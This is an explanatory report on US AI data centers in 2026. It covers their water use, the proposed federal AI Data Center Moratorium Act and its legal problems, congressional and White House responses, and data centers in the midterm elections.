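The developer of a planned data center in Newton County, Georgia, asked for about 6 million gallons of water a day in 2025, more than the county's system could provide. According to Han and colleagues, local water rates could rise 33 percent over two years to pay for expanding the system, compared with a usual increase of about 2 percent a year. Other growth accounts for some of that cost, and outside funding could reduce it. Developers elsewhere have paid for such work themselves. One technology company agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewer improvements in Leesburg, Virginia, in return for about 640,000 gallons a day.

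Data centers use a small share of the Phoenix area's water, even though the climate is dry. Grist cites an estimate by Ceres, a sustainability group, that they used about 385 million gallons a year. Ceres projected that this could grow tenfold, which would still be about 1 percent of residential use and less than half a percent of all the water the region used in 2024.

But desert areas may have no spare water, so a new data center there may get water only if someone else gives it up. Marana, a town near Tucson, decided in December 2024 not to supply drinking water for data center cooling. A developer that later won approval to build there planned to get nonpotable water from an irrigation district instead. In Imperial County, California, a developer tried to take farmland out of production and use the water for a data center. The irrigation district refused, and the developer sued, according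 to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

Many utilities could avoid straining their water supplies by requiring data centers to use dry cooling or treated wastewater. West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa said in 2022 that it would consider new data centers only if they could substantially cut their peak water use. Such limits are one alternative to a moratorium, though dry cooling would increase demand on the electric grid.

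### What operators disclose

Residents often can't find out how much water a proposed data center will use. Agreements between utilities and operators may limit what either can reveal, and utilities usually combine data centers with their other customers when they report totals. The US Geological Survey has not published separate estimates of commercial water use since 1995.

Companies' own reports are hard to compare because they follow no common standard, as the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* (2025) points out. Most give an annual total for all of a company's data centers, but no figure for each site's busiest day. Some leave out buildings the company rents.

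Even public figures on water use can mislead. Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is registered to consume more than 23 million gallons a day, or 8.4 billion a year, which is nearly half of what all US data centers used directly in 2023, but Meta says it will use 500 to 600 million gallons a year. Both figures appear in local reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service, and either side could quote the one that supports its case.

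As of July 2026, no general federal rule required data centers to report their water use. Congress had passed one narrow measure, which requires the Defense Department to estimate how much water and electricity new or expanded data centers on military bases would need. A broader bill, the Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act (S. 4213 and H.R. 9825), would require operators of sites with a peak power demand of at least 25 MW to file a yearly report giving their monthly water use, its source, and projections for at least five years. The bill was still in committee at the end of July.

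States have been more active. ITIF notes that legislators in Virginia, New Jersey and California have passed bills requiring data centers to report water use. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in October 2025. Texas ordered its utility commission to survey data centers and cryptocurrency mines about their energy and water use, with a report due by the end of 2026.

A utility can't tell from annual or monthly totals whether it can cope with a heat wave, so Han and colleagues recommend that operators also report their peak use. The Wisconsin project would use an average of 23,000 gallons a day, but 700,000 at its peak.

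## What would the moratorium bill do, and could Congress enact it?

The moratorium bill's main effect would be to stop nearly all construction of AI data centers in the United States. It would also stop upgrades at existing sites, ban most exports of AI computing equipment, and require much more disclosure than any of these water rules. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version (H.R. 9442) in June. Congress probably has the constitutional power to enact it, though some owners of half-built sites might be entitled to compensation. The bill has not become law, although leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

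### Which data centers would have to stop?

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data center as all the buildings, equipment and fixed items, such as server racks, on one site or on connected sites under common ownership or control. A developer therefore could not escape the bill by dividing a 60 MW campus among four subsidiaries. The site must also meet at least one of these tests:

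- Its owner or tenants use it to develop or run AI models "at scale."
- It has a capacity or peak demand above 20 MW, and its design allows it either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or to cool components directly with liquid.

The bill does not define "at scale," and the AI test has no minimum size, so a small university computing center might qualify. The equipment test could include large sites that do little or no AI work. On a literal reading, one 20-kilowatt rack is enough, and 20 of the most power-hungry AI chips alone would need that much power. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary cloud and corporate data centers can also have these features. Purser says AI made up about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

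The bill's official title mentions only "new data centers," but the halt also applies to "upgrading" existing ones, another term the bill does not define. Because the bill's definition of a data center includes server racks, installing new racks would probably count as upgrading. If replacing worn-out chips also counted, the country's AI computing capacity would gradually shrink during the pause. Owners might also be unable to replace diesel generators with batteries, or evaporative cooling with dry coolers, because the bill makes no exception for repairs or environmental improvements.

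### Would a half-built 150 MW site have to stop?

Suppose a developer has every permit for a 150 MW data center, has finished the outer walls, and plans to fill it with liquid-cooled AI servers. The site is above 20 MW and its design meets the equipment test, so it would count as an AI data center even with no servers installed. Construction "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law, so the developer would have to stop work that day. The bill has no exemption for projects that already have permits and no grace period for making an unfinished building safe.

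The developer could still finish a different kind of data center. Even at 150 MW, the building would fall outside the definition if it used air cooling, each rack drew less than 20 kilowatts, and it did no large-scale AI work. If half the site were already open, that half could keep running, because the bill does not restrict operation. But the developer could not install AI servers in the other half.

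If the developer had borrowed $1 billion at 7 percent, it would pay $70 million in interest for each year of the pause while earning nothing from the unfinished building.

The bill sets no fine or other penalty for a developer who kept building during the moratorium, so the consequences are less clear. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but many data centers need no federal permit. The Justice Department would probably have to ask a court to order the developer to stop.

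### What would end the pause?

The pause would continue until Congress passed one or more laws to "ensure" that:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
- Workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share technology companies' wealth with the public.
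- New and upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Communities that a data center would affect can approve or reject it.
- AI data centers receive no government subsidies for construction, upgrades or operation.
- They create union jobs with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for a construction project before work begins.

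One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

Some of the conditions may be impossible to meet if taken literally. Any large building does some environmental harm, and the bill doesn't say how much is acceptable. A site would probably need new clean power to meet the climate condition. Even if it paid for its own power lines, it could still fail the condition on electricity bills by raising wholesale power prices. Preventing job displacement is even harder, and no country has a proven way to do it.

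In practice, Congress would decide whether it had met the conditions. One Congress cannot bind a later one, so a future Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The only condition with much legal force is the requirement that Congress expressly repeal the moratorium. Repeal would still be difficult, because it would take a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place even if most of Congress wanted to lift it.

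Some supporters of a national pause want a different design. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, cites the bill as a strong example in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, but recommends a pause with a time limit. It also wants any federal rules to leave states and local governments free to set stricter ones. The bill has neither a time limit nor this guarantee.

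### Quarterly reports and the export ban

The bill would fill many of the gaps in public information about data centers. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's electricity and water use, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, emissions, jobs, wages and financing. The reports would also list agreements with utilities and governments and include air quality readings from the edge of each site, which would help residents in places like Memphis. But the bill does not require data on water use on the busiest day, the figure a local utility most needs.

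Each report would also have to certify that the data center had used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing data centers could not meet this requirement because states such as Virginia and Georgia exempt them from some taxes. The bill specifies no consequence for them.

The export ban would begin as soon as the bill became law. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage systems for large-scale AI use to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the bill's list. The ban would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the purpose is to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI that "destroys the planet."

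The United States would not yet have the laws it was demanding of other countries. Few if any other governments are likely to have all of them, including advance approval of AI products, protection against job displacement, and union labor at data centers. The Commerce Department could interpret "comparable" loosely, but a strict reading would block exports to nearly every country, including close allies. The bill also defines "AI data center" only for the moratorium section, leaving the term undefined in the export section.

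The House version has the same provisions. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* calls the two bills identical and dates the House introduction to 24 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft from earlier that month, still gives the March figure for Elon Musk's wealth, $826.6 billion, "as of the date of introduction." The sponsors evidently did not fix the drafting problems or add a time limit in the three months between the bills.

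### How the bill differs from the December letter

Compared with the December letter, the bill covers fewer types of data centers but would restrict them more.

| | December letter | Moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | All new ones | AI data centers, new and existing |
| What would stop | Approval and construction | Construction and upgrades |
| Half-built sites | Unclear | Would have to stop |
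| End of the pause | When adequate regulations exist | When Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends it |
| Chip exports | Not mentioned | Ban on exports to countries without comparable laws |
| Main reasons | Electricity, water, fossil fuels and bills | Job losses and the dangers of AI |

Four of the letter's five claims concern electricity, water, fossil fuels or household bills. The bill's findings, which give the reasons for the law, are mostly quotations from technology executives and researchers. Musk, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates and others predict that AI will replace human workers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, puts the chance that it will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. Only one finding mentions a data center's use of resources, at a site in Louisiana that would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The findings don't mention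 water, climate change or household bills, although the conditions for ending the pause cover bills, the climate and the environment.

The findings also cite a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers asked AI companies to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. The bill would instead stop data center construction and let companies keep training new models on the computers they already had. Two of the executives in the findings, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, supported a slowdown only if other countries joined. In the quoted statements, no one asks for a halt to data center construction.

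Sanders has emphasized these broader concerns from the start. His first call for a pause, in December 2025, cited AI's effects on employment and children's development, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). In February, in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs but said the environmental impact was not the only concern.

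Food & Water Watch supports the bill for different reasons. Its web page *Congress*, which helps supporters write to their representatives, emphasizes electricity costs, water and the climate. The page's sample message repeats the flawed comparison with the water use of 18.5 million households and calls for a halt to "all new data centers," which the bill would not impose.

Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, accuses the sponsors of choosing a moratorium first and then collecting unrelated fears to justify it. Omaar works for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, a think tank that opposes halting construction. The criticism is partly right, because a construction halt would not protect workers from AI that runs on existing computers. But the sponsors also want the halt to pressure Congress to pass other laws, which could address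 jobs directly.

### Would stopping data centers make AI safer?

Some AI safety researchers see computing power as a good way to control AI. Developers need tens of thousands of specialized chips, housed in large data centers, to train the most capable models. Unlike software, which anyone can copy, these data centers are hard to hide or move.

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* argues that a pause would also give leverage to people who want rules on AI safety, child welfare and labor rights, while giving local opponents of data centers the delay they want. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the AI safeguards group Public First Action, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by betting on very limited regulation, because if that failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." His warning does not amount to an endorsement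 of the bill.

The organizers of a San Francisco protest on 21 March 2026 were more enthusiastic about Sanders's support. Understanding AI calls the protest, with about 200 people, the largest on AI safety in US history. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the danger of human extinction. But the protesters' main demand was for AI companies to agree to pause if their competitors did, and they were not asking for a halt to data center construction.

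Purser shares many of Sanders's concerns about AI but calls the moratorium an "attempted double-bank shot" because it would regulate buildings to limit computing power and thereby slow AI. Purser expects companies to build elsewhere, as they did when Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Data center capacity in the Middle East could grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. If AI development moved abroad, the United States would have less influence over it.

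Singapore is an imperfect comparison because it had no control over the chips that went to its neighbors. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the United States already restricts some that foreign factories make with American technology. For the first few years, a strictly enforced export ban could therefore make it much harder to move AI development abroad. Purser objects that the ban would use up this advantage to press American labor and environmental policies on other countries, and would encourage them to develop their own chips. The bill might slow AI more than Purser expects, but it would probably do serious harm to diplomatic relations.

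AI would also keep improving during a pause. Companies could shift existing chips from serving customers to training, or get better results from the same equipment. When the pause ended, they might quickly install several years' worth of better chips, causing a sudden jump in what AI could do. Any safety benefit would depend on how governments and researchers used the time, and the bill provides no money for safety research.

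Purser would rather regulate AI itself. The proposals include a stronger federal AI safety institute that could require tests of the most advanced models, legal protection for employees who report dangers, and better unemployment insurance. Congress could pass any of these without stopping data center construction. It could also pass the bill's requirement for federal approval of AI products without the moratorium.

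The political effect is harder to predict. Purser worries that a moratorium proposed by progressive politicians could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. A commenter on Purser's article saw the bill as a way to introduce the risks of advanced AI to people who worry about jobs or the environment.

But the two groups do not always agree. According to Understanding AI, some AI safety advocates think data center opponents exaggerate the water problem. The technology writer Brian Merchant told the publication that Sanders's warnings about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

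### Congress's power over commerce

The Constitution gives Congress a limited set of powers, including the power to regulate commerce among the states. Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Source of National Police Power* explains that the commerce power covers the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it.

A Congressional Research Service report of 3 September 2026 concludes that Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to regulate the design, location, construction and operation of data centers, according to the website Legis1. Lower courts have widely held that the internet is both a channel of interstate commerce and a tool for conducting it. Data centers are vital to the internet, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

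Congress can also regulate local economic activity that affects a national market. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* traces this rule to *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), about wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, and *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), about homegrown marijuana. The Supreme Court upheld federal limits in both cases because many people doing the same thing could affect the wider market. AI data centers have a more obvious effect because they buy equipment from other states, serve customers across the country, and use enough power that their demand can raise bills in several states at once, as it did in PJM's auctions.

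No court has decided whether the commerce power covers data centers, because Congress has never broadly restricted their construction and developers have had no federal rule to challenge. Land use is traditionally a state and local matter, and in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) the Supreme Court required very clear language before it would read a federal law as intruding on that authority. The bill's halt on construction is clear enough, but its findings contain almost nothing about interstate commerce. Congress doesn't have to include such findings, but adding evidence about regional power markets would make the law easier to defend.

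The conditions for lifting the moratorium could cause more legal trouble than the halt itself. Davidson (2026) reports in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* that analysts consider the extent of federal authority over data centers untested. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects courts to settle disputes in which both a state and FERC claim authority. A federal guarantee that data centers would not raise household bills could easily lead to such a dispute, because state regulators set household rates.

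### Why Congress could not simply order states to stop approving data centers

Even where Congress has power over a subject, it cannot make state officials carry out its policy. The Congressional Research Service (2018) calls this the anti-commandeering doctrine. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Congress could have banned the betting itself, but it could not tell state legislatures what laws to pass.

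The moratorium bill mostly avoids this problem because it prohibits construction and leaves state permits alone. A county could still approve a data center, but the developer could not build it. The December letter also asked Congress to halt "approval", and a law ordering county officials to refuse permits would probably be unconstitutional.

Congress would also need to draft the conditions carefully. It probably could not forbid a state legislature from offering data centers a tax break, but it could forbid companies from accepting one. Nor could it order states to let towns vote on projects, but it could prohibit construction unless the town had agreed.

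Congress could also use money to influence the states. Legis1 reports that one proposal would give certain Energy Department grants only to states whose regulators certify that households and small businesses are not paying for data centers' electricity demand. Such conditions must be clear, generally relate to the grant's purpose, and leave states a real choice to refuse the money. A state that would rather have data centers could turn down the grant, so this approach might not "ensure" these protections nationwide.

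### Would owners be entitled to compensation?

The owner of the half-built 150 MW site might first argue that its permits gave it a right to finish. Many states protect developers who have spent heavily in reliance on a valid permit. WilmerHale describes a lawsuit in Chatham County, North Carolina, where a company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county confirmed that the zoning allowed it. The company argues that a later county moratorium cannot take away its right to build. But this argument would not stop a national moratorium, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

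The owner would have a better chance under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court has held that a regulation can be a taking even if the government never occupies the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it held that the government must generally compensate owners when a regulation permanently prevents all economic use of their property.

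The most relevant case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a new plan. Landowners argued that losing the use of their land for that long automatically entitled them to compensation. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, partly because the land would recover its value once the ban ended.

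Courts must instead judge a temporary ban on its facts, using the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much money the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations for the investment, and what kind of action the government took. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but it set no maximum length.

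The federal government would have some strong arguments under this test. The moratorium would apply to the whole industry, and most owners could still use their land for something else, such as a warehouse or an ordinary data center. A company that had bought land but not started building would probably have a weak claim.

The owner of the 150 MW site would have a stronger claim, having relied on valid permits and put up a specialized building that might be worth little for any other purpose. The lack of an end date would also help the owner. At Lake Tahoe, planners were working on rules that would let some building resume, but this pause could last indefinitely if Congress failed to act, so a court might treat it as permanent. The owner would still have to show that the property had no other economic use to win automatic compensation under *Lucas*.

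An owner who won would usually receive money rather than permission to build. Owners would have to bring most large claims in the US Court of Federal Claims, where cases can take years, and the moratorium would remain in force in the meantime. Congress could avoid many of the strongest claims by exempting projects already under construction, but neither version of the bill does so.

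## How have Congress, the White House and voters responded?

Congress has not passed a limit on data center construction and is unlikely to enact a national moratorium while Donald Trump is president. But support for one has grown quickly. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea in March 2026, yet at least 47 candidates who campaigned on a federal moratorium won seats in Congress that November.

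### From the December letter to the moratorium bill

The December letter drew little support in Congress. E&E News headlined its story *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*. Sanders was an early exception, endorsing a pause the same month.

The administration was already trying to speed up construction. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directing agencies to streamline environmental reviews for large projects and offer federal land for them. The order does little to speed up the many projects that need no federal permit.

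When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March 2026, Daly judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had warned that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed, refusing to "help hand the lead in AI to China."

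### Pallone's call, and the party's hesitation

On 24 June, Frank Pallone of New Jersey became the first powerful House member to support a national moratorium. He is the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most House legislation on data centers and energy. At a subcommittee session on narrower bills, he said that "Congress should take this political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium" (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*).

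Few colleagues followed. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) wrote in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the approach was still "radioactive." House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not discussed it with Pallone and said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment."

In late July, Pallone threatened a nationwide moratorium if Democrats won the House, according to Siegel (2026) in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*. He argued that construction should halt unless the technology had guardrails. That suggests he might accept strong rules instead of a pause, whereas the moratorium bill would stop construction before Congress wrote the rules.

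Two weeks after the midterm elections, on 17 November, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol in support of the bill. The Times Republican names four current or incoming House Democrats who called for a moratorium:

- Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor of the House bill, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor.
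- Chellie Pingree of Maine, who blamed data centers for higher costs and a strained grid, is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget.
- Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan had just won their first terms.

The next day, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed to a pause. Neither chamber has voted on the moratorium bill. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

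### What Congress took up instead

The House focused on a much weaker measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill would amend a 1978 utility law to make state regulators consider standards under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require. Regulators would have a year to begin and two years to finish, and could then decide to change nothing.

Guthrie had a local reason to act. *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) describes his district as one of the country's data center battlegrounds. In June, he said he wanted to write into law a pledge by companies to pay for their own power, according to *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation* (Quiñones, 2026).

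The committee approved the bill 52–0. The original version applied to any customer with high peak demand, and steelmakers objected. According to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), the committee limited the bill to facilities that mainly store data or run computations, and the American Iron and Steel Institute then dropped its opposition. The House passed the bill 417–3 on 16 September, with Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez voting against it.

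Despite that margin, Republicans had argued for weeks about how to answer the backlash, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). Many of the bill's Republican cosponsors were in close races, as was its lead sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado.

The bill then stalled in the Senate. On 17 September, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican also facing a difficult election, asked the chamber to pass it without a recorded vote. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, objected. He offered his own bill, which would require data centers and other large customers to pay for the grid infrastructure they need, and a Republican objected to that, as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) recounts.

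On 30 September a Senate motion to take up the House bill failed 57–43, three short of the 60 votes needed. Four Democrats voted yes: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer calling the measure "toothless," while Republican leader John Thune accused Democrats of wanting to deny his party a win before the election.

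The bill would not have forced any state to change its rates, and many states were already adopting large-load tariffs. But nearly every House Democrat had voted for the same text two weeks earlier, so the approaching election probably influenced the Senate vote. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill was useful as a sign of bipartisan support for what states were doing, but its direct effect would be more limited.

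Heinrich's version would better protect households from the cost of new lines and substations. Neither bill clearly addresses the payments to power plants in PJM's capacity auctions, the cost that has most visibly raised electricity bills.

### The White House pledge

Trump responded to the same complaint in March 2026 by inviting technology companies to the White House to sign a voluntary agreement, which became known as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. He said the companies "need some PR help" because people thought a new data center would raise their electricity prices. Daly reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon promised to build or buy new power generation for their data centers and to cover the cost of infrastructure upgrades. By September more than 300 companies, utilities and electric cooperatives had signed.

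As written, the pledge goes further than the House bill, because new power plants would ease the shortage behind PJM's high prices. But it is voluntary, and even if every company honored it, customers could pay higher prices for several years before the new plants opened.

In a blueprint issued in March, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to keep electricity costs from surging. The effect on local moratoriums would depend on how Congress wrote the law, because preempting state rules on AI products would not necessarily affect a county's power to refuse a building permit.

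Trump continued to strongly support data centers as the election approached. In August he posted that the only reason for a community not to want data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor." By then, polls suggested that most Americans did not want a data center nearby.

### What the polls asked

About seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area, according to a Gallup poll. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) dates the poll to May, while *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), from the campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union, dates it to March. Gallup may have interviewed people in March and published the results in May.

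The University of Massachusetts Amherst found nearly the same thing when it surveyed 1,000 people in late August. Sixty-five percent said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, Roll Call reports.

| Group | Would oppose a local AI data center |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 65% |
| Democrats | 76% |
| Independents | 71% |
| Republicans | 52% |

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of at least 3 percentage points, and the margin for a single party is larger. The survey therefore cannot establish that most Republicans are opposed, but it shows that Republicans are far from united behind Trump's position.

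Both polls asked about a nearby site. Someone who does not want a data center down the road may welcome one in another state, or may accept the nearby one if the developer pays for the power lines. Slade and colleagues blur this difference when they report that Gallup found 70 percent of Americans disapprove of data centers in general. Free Press Action's *Tell the Incoming Congress*, a petition for a federal moratorium, also goes beyond the evidence when it tells lawmakers that "the people have spoken" in the midterms, although no national ballot asked about a halt.

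### Data centers in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with a landslide majority in the House. Data centers were unusually prominent in the campaign. Candidates and groups spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact cited in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one, so they spent at least $285 million.

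Newsweek gives a lower figure of $140 million for anti-data center advertising by Democratic campaigns and their allies. The two totals probably measure different things. AdImpact would count a cost-of-living ad that mentioned data centers in a single line, even if Newsweek did not.

Results from both reports, and from Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, include several races in which candidates made data centers a major theme:

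| Race | Result | Data centers in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, US Senate | Sherrod Brown (D) beat Jon Husted (R) | Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies |
| South Carolina, US Senate | Annie Andrews (D) beat Darline Graham (R) | Andrews's ads called the senator "Data Center Darline" |
| Michigan, US Senate | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won | El-Sayed backed a local moratorium and federal regulation |
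| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa (D) beat Greg Abbott (R) | Hinojosa called for a statewide moratorium |
| Wisconsin, governor | David Crowley (D) won | Crowley dropped his opposition to a moratorium during the campaign |
| Georgia, Public Service Commission | Democrats gained control for the first time since 1996 | Effect on utility bills |

These results don't prove that data centers decided the elections. The Associated Press found that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, and candidates usually raised them as part of a broader argument about the cost of living. Democrats also did well in places where data centers were a minor issue.

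Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. But it did not say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. The average Republican leaned toward supporting data centers, so the losers would probably include many boosters even if the defeats were random.

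Several of the defeated Republicans, including Evans, Husted, Jen Kiggans of Virginia and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania, had also backed the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill was modest and their support came late in the campaign, though it may have won them some votes.

The link to data centers is more plausible where bills had clearly gone up. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. New Jersey households had been paying for PJM's higher capacity prices since June 2025. Georgia's result is also suggestive, because voters unhappy about their bills were choosing members of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates.

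Voters responded most directly through local ballot measures. Slade and colleagues count 47 measures to restrict data centers, of which 44 passed, with 77 percent of all votes in favor. They also report that all but one passed and that officials were still counting votes on eight, so the exact number that passed is uncertain. Ohio had 21 of the measures. An organizer told Ruddock that more than 70 percent of voters supported the restrictions in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton.

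Those are large margins, but the measures drew only about 266,000 votes, an average of fewer than 6,000 each. The votes were held mostly in places where residents had already organized against data centers. The results strongly suggest that such communities want local control, but they are weak evidence of what the country thinks of a national halt.

Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars through a network of related groups but had little to show for it, according to Ruddock. In South Carolina, Graham lost despite receiving $4.5 million from AI donors. Andrews's ads portrayed the senator as more interested in data centers than in constituents' living costs.

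After the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked governments for "clear rules." Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told the Associated Press that winning candidates would want to keep their promises of moratoriums. He warned that communities could then lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

### Where the parties divide

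Far more of the Democratic winners supported regulation than a moratorium. Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, examined the 34 governor's races that the Associated Press had called and found that 32 of the winners supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, while Hinojosa wanted construction to stop until the legislature could act.

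Slade and colleagues count 47 winning candidates as supporters of a federal moratorium, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. The 47 would make up less than a tenth of Congress's 535 members. The true number of supporters is higher, because the count is a minimum and leaves out senators such as Sanders who were not up for election. But a House majority takes 218 votes, and Jeffries had not endorsed a federal moratorium when reporters asked him in the summer.

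Republicans are divided too, mostly between national leaders and local politicians. In Wisconsin, Crowley's Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line. Abbott encouraged data centers to come to Texas before ordering his own pause on grid connections in August. A data center proposal in Box Elder County, Utah, helped unseat the Republican president of the state senate and two county commissioners, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. In Washington, however, Republican leaders still describe data centers as essential to competition with China. Even Husted and Evans presented their ratepayer bill as a way to keep construction going.

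### What the new Democratic majorities can do

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but a Senate filibuster could stop most bills, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With Fetterman opposed and no Republican leader in favor, a national moratorium has almost no chance of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

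The majorities can still act without the president. If Pallone becomes chair of Energy and Commerce, he can hold hearings, bring the moratorium bill to a committee vote, and demand documents from utilities and developers. That could make confidential utility contracts public. Either chamber can also block the law the White House wants, which would override state AI rules.

Pingree's subcommittee could use a spending bill to impose a narrower limit, barring the Interior Department from using its budget to approve data centers on public land. Senate Republicans might block the bill, and Trump could veto it, but either would put the department's funding at risk. The limit would not affect the much larger number of projects on private land.

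A law on electricity costs has a better chance than a pause. The House vote of 417–3 was far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump would find it awkward to reject a bill based on his pledge. Senate Democrats can now insist that payment be mandatory, as Heinrich proposed. It is uncertain whether enough Republicans would accept that, since the party has so far voted only to make states consider it.

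## What have state and local moratoriums done so far?

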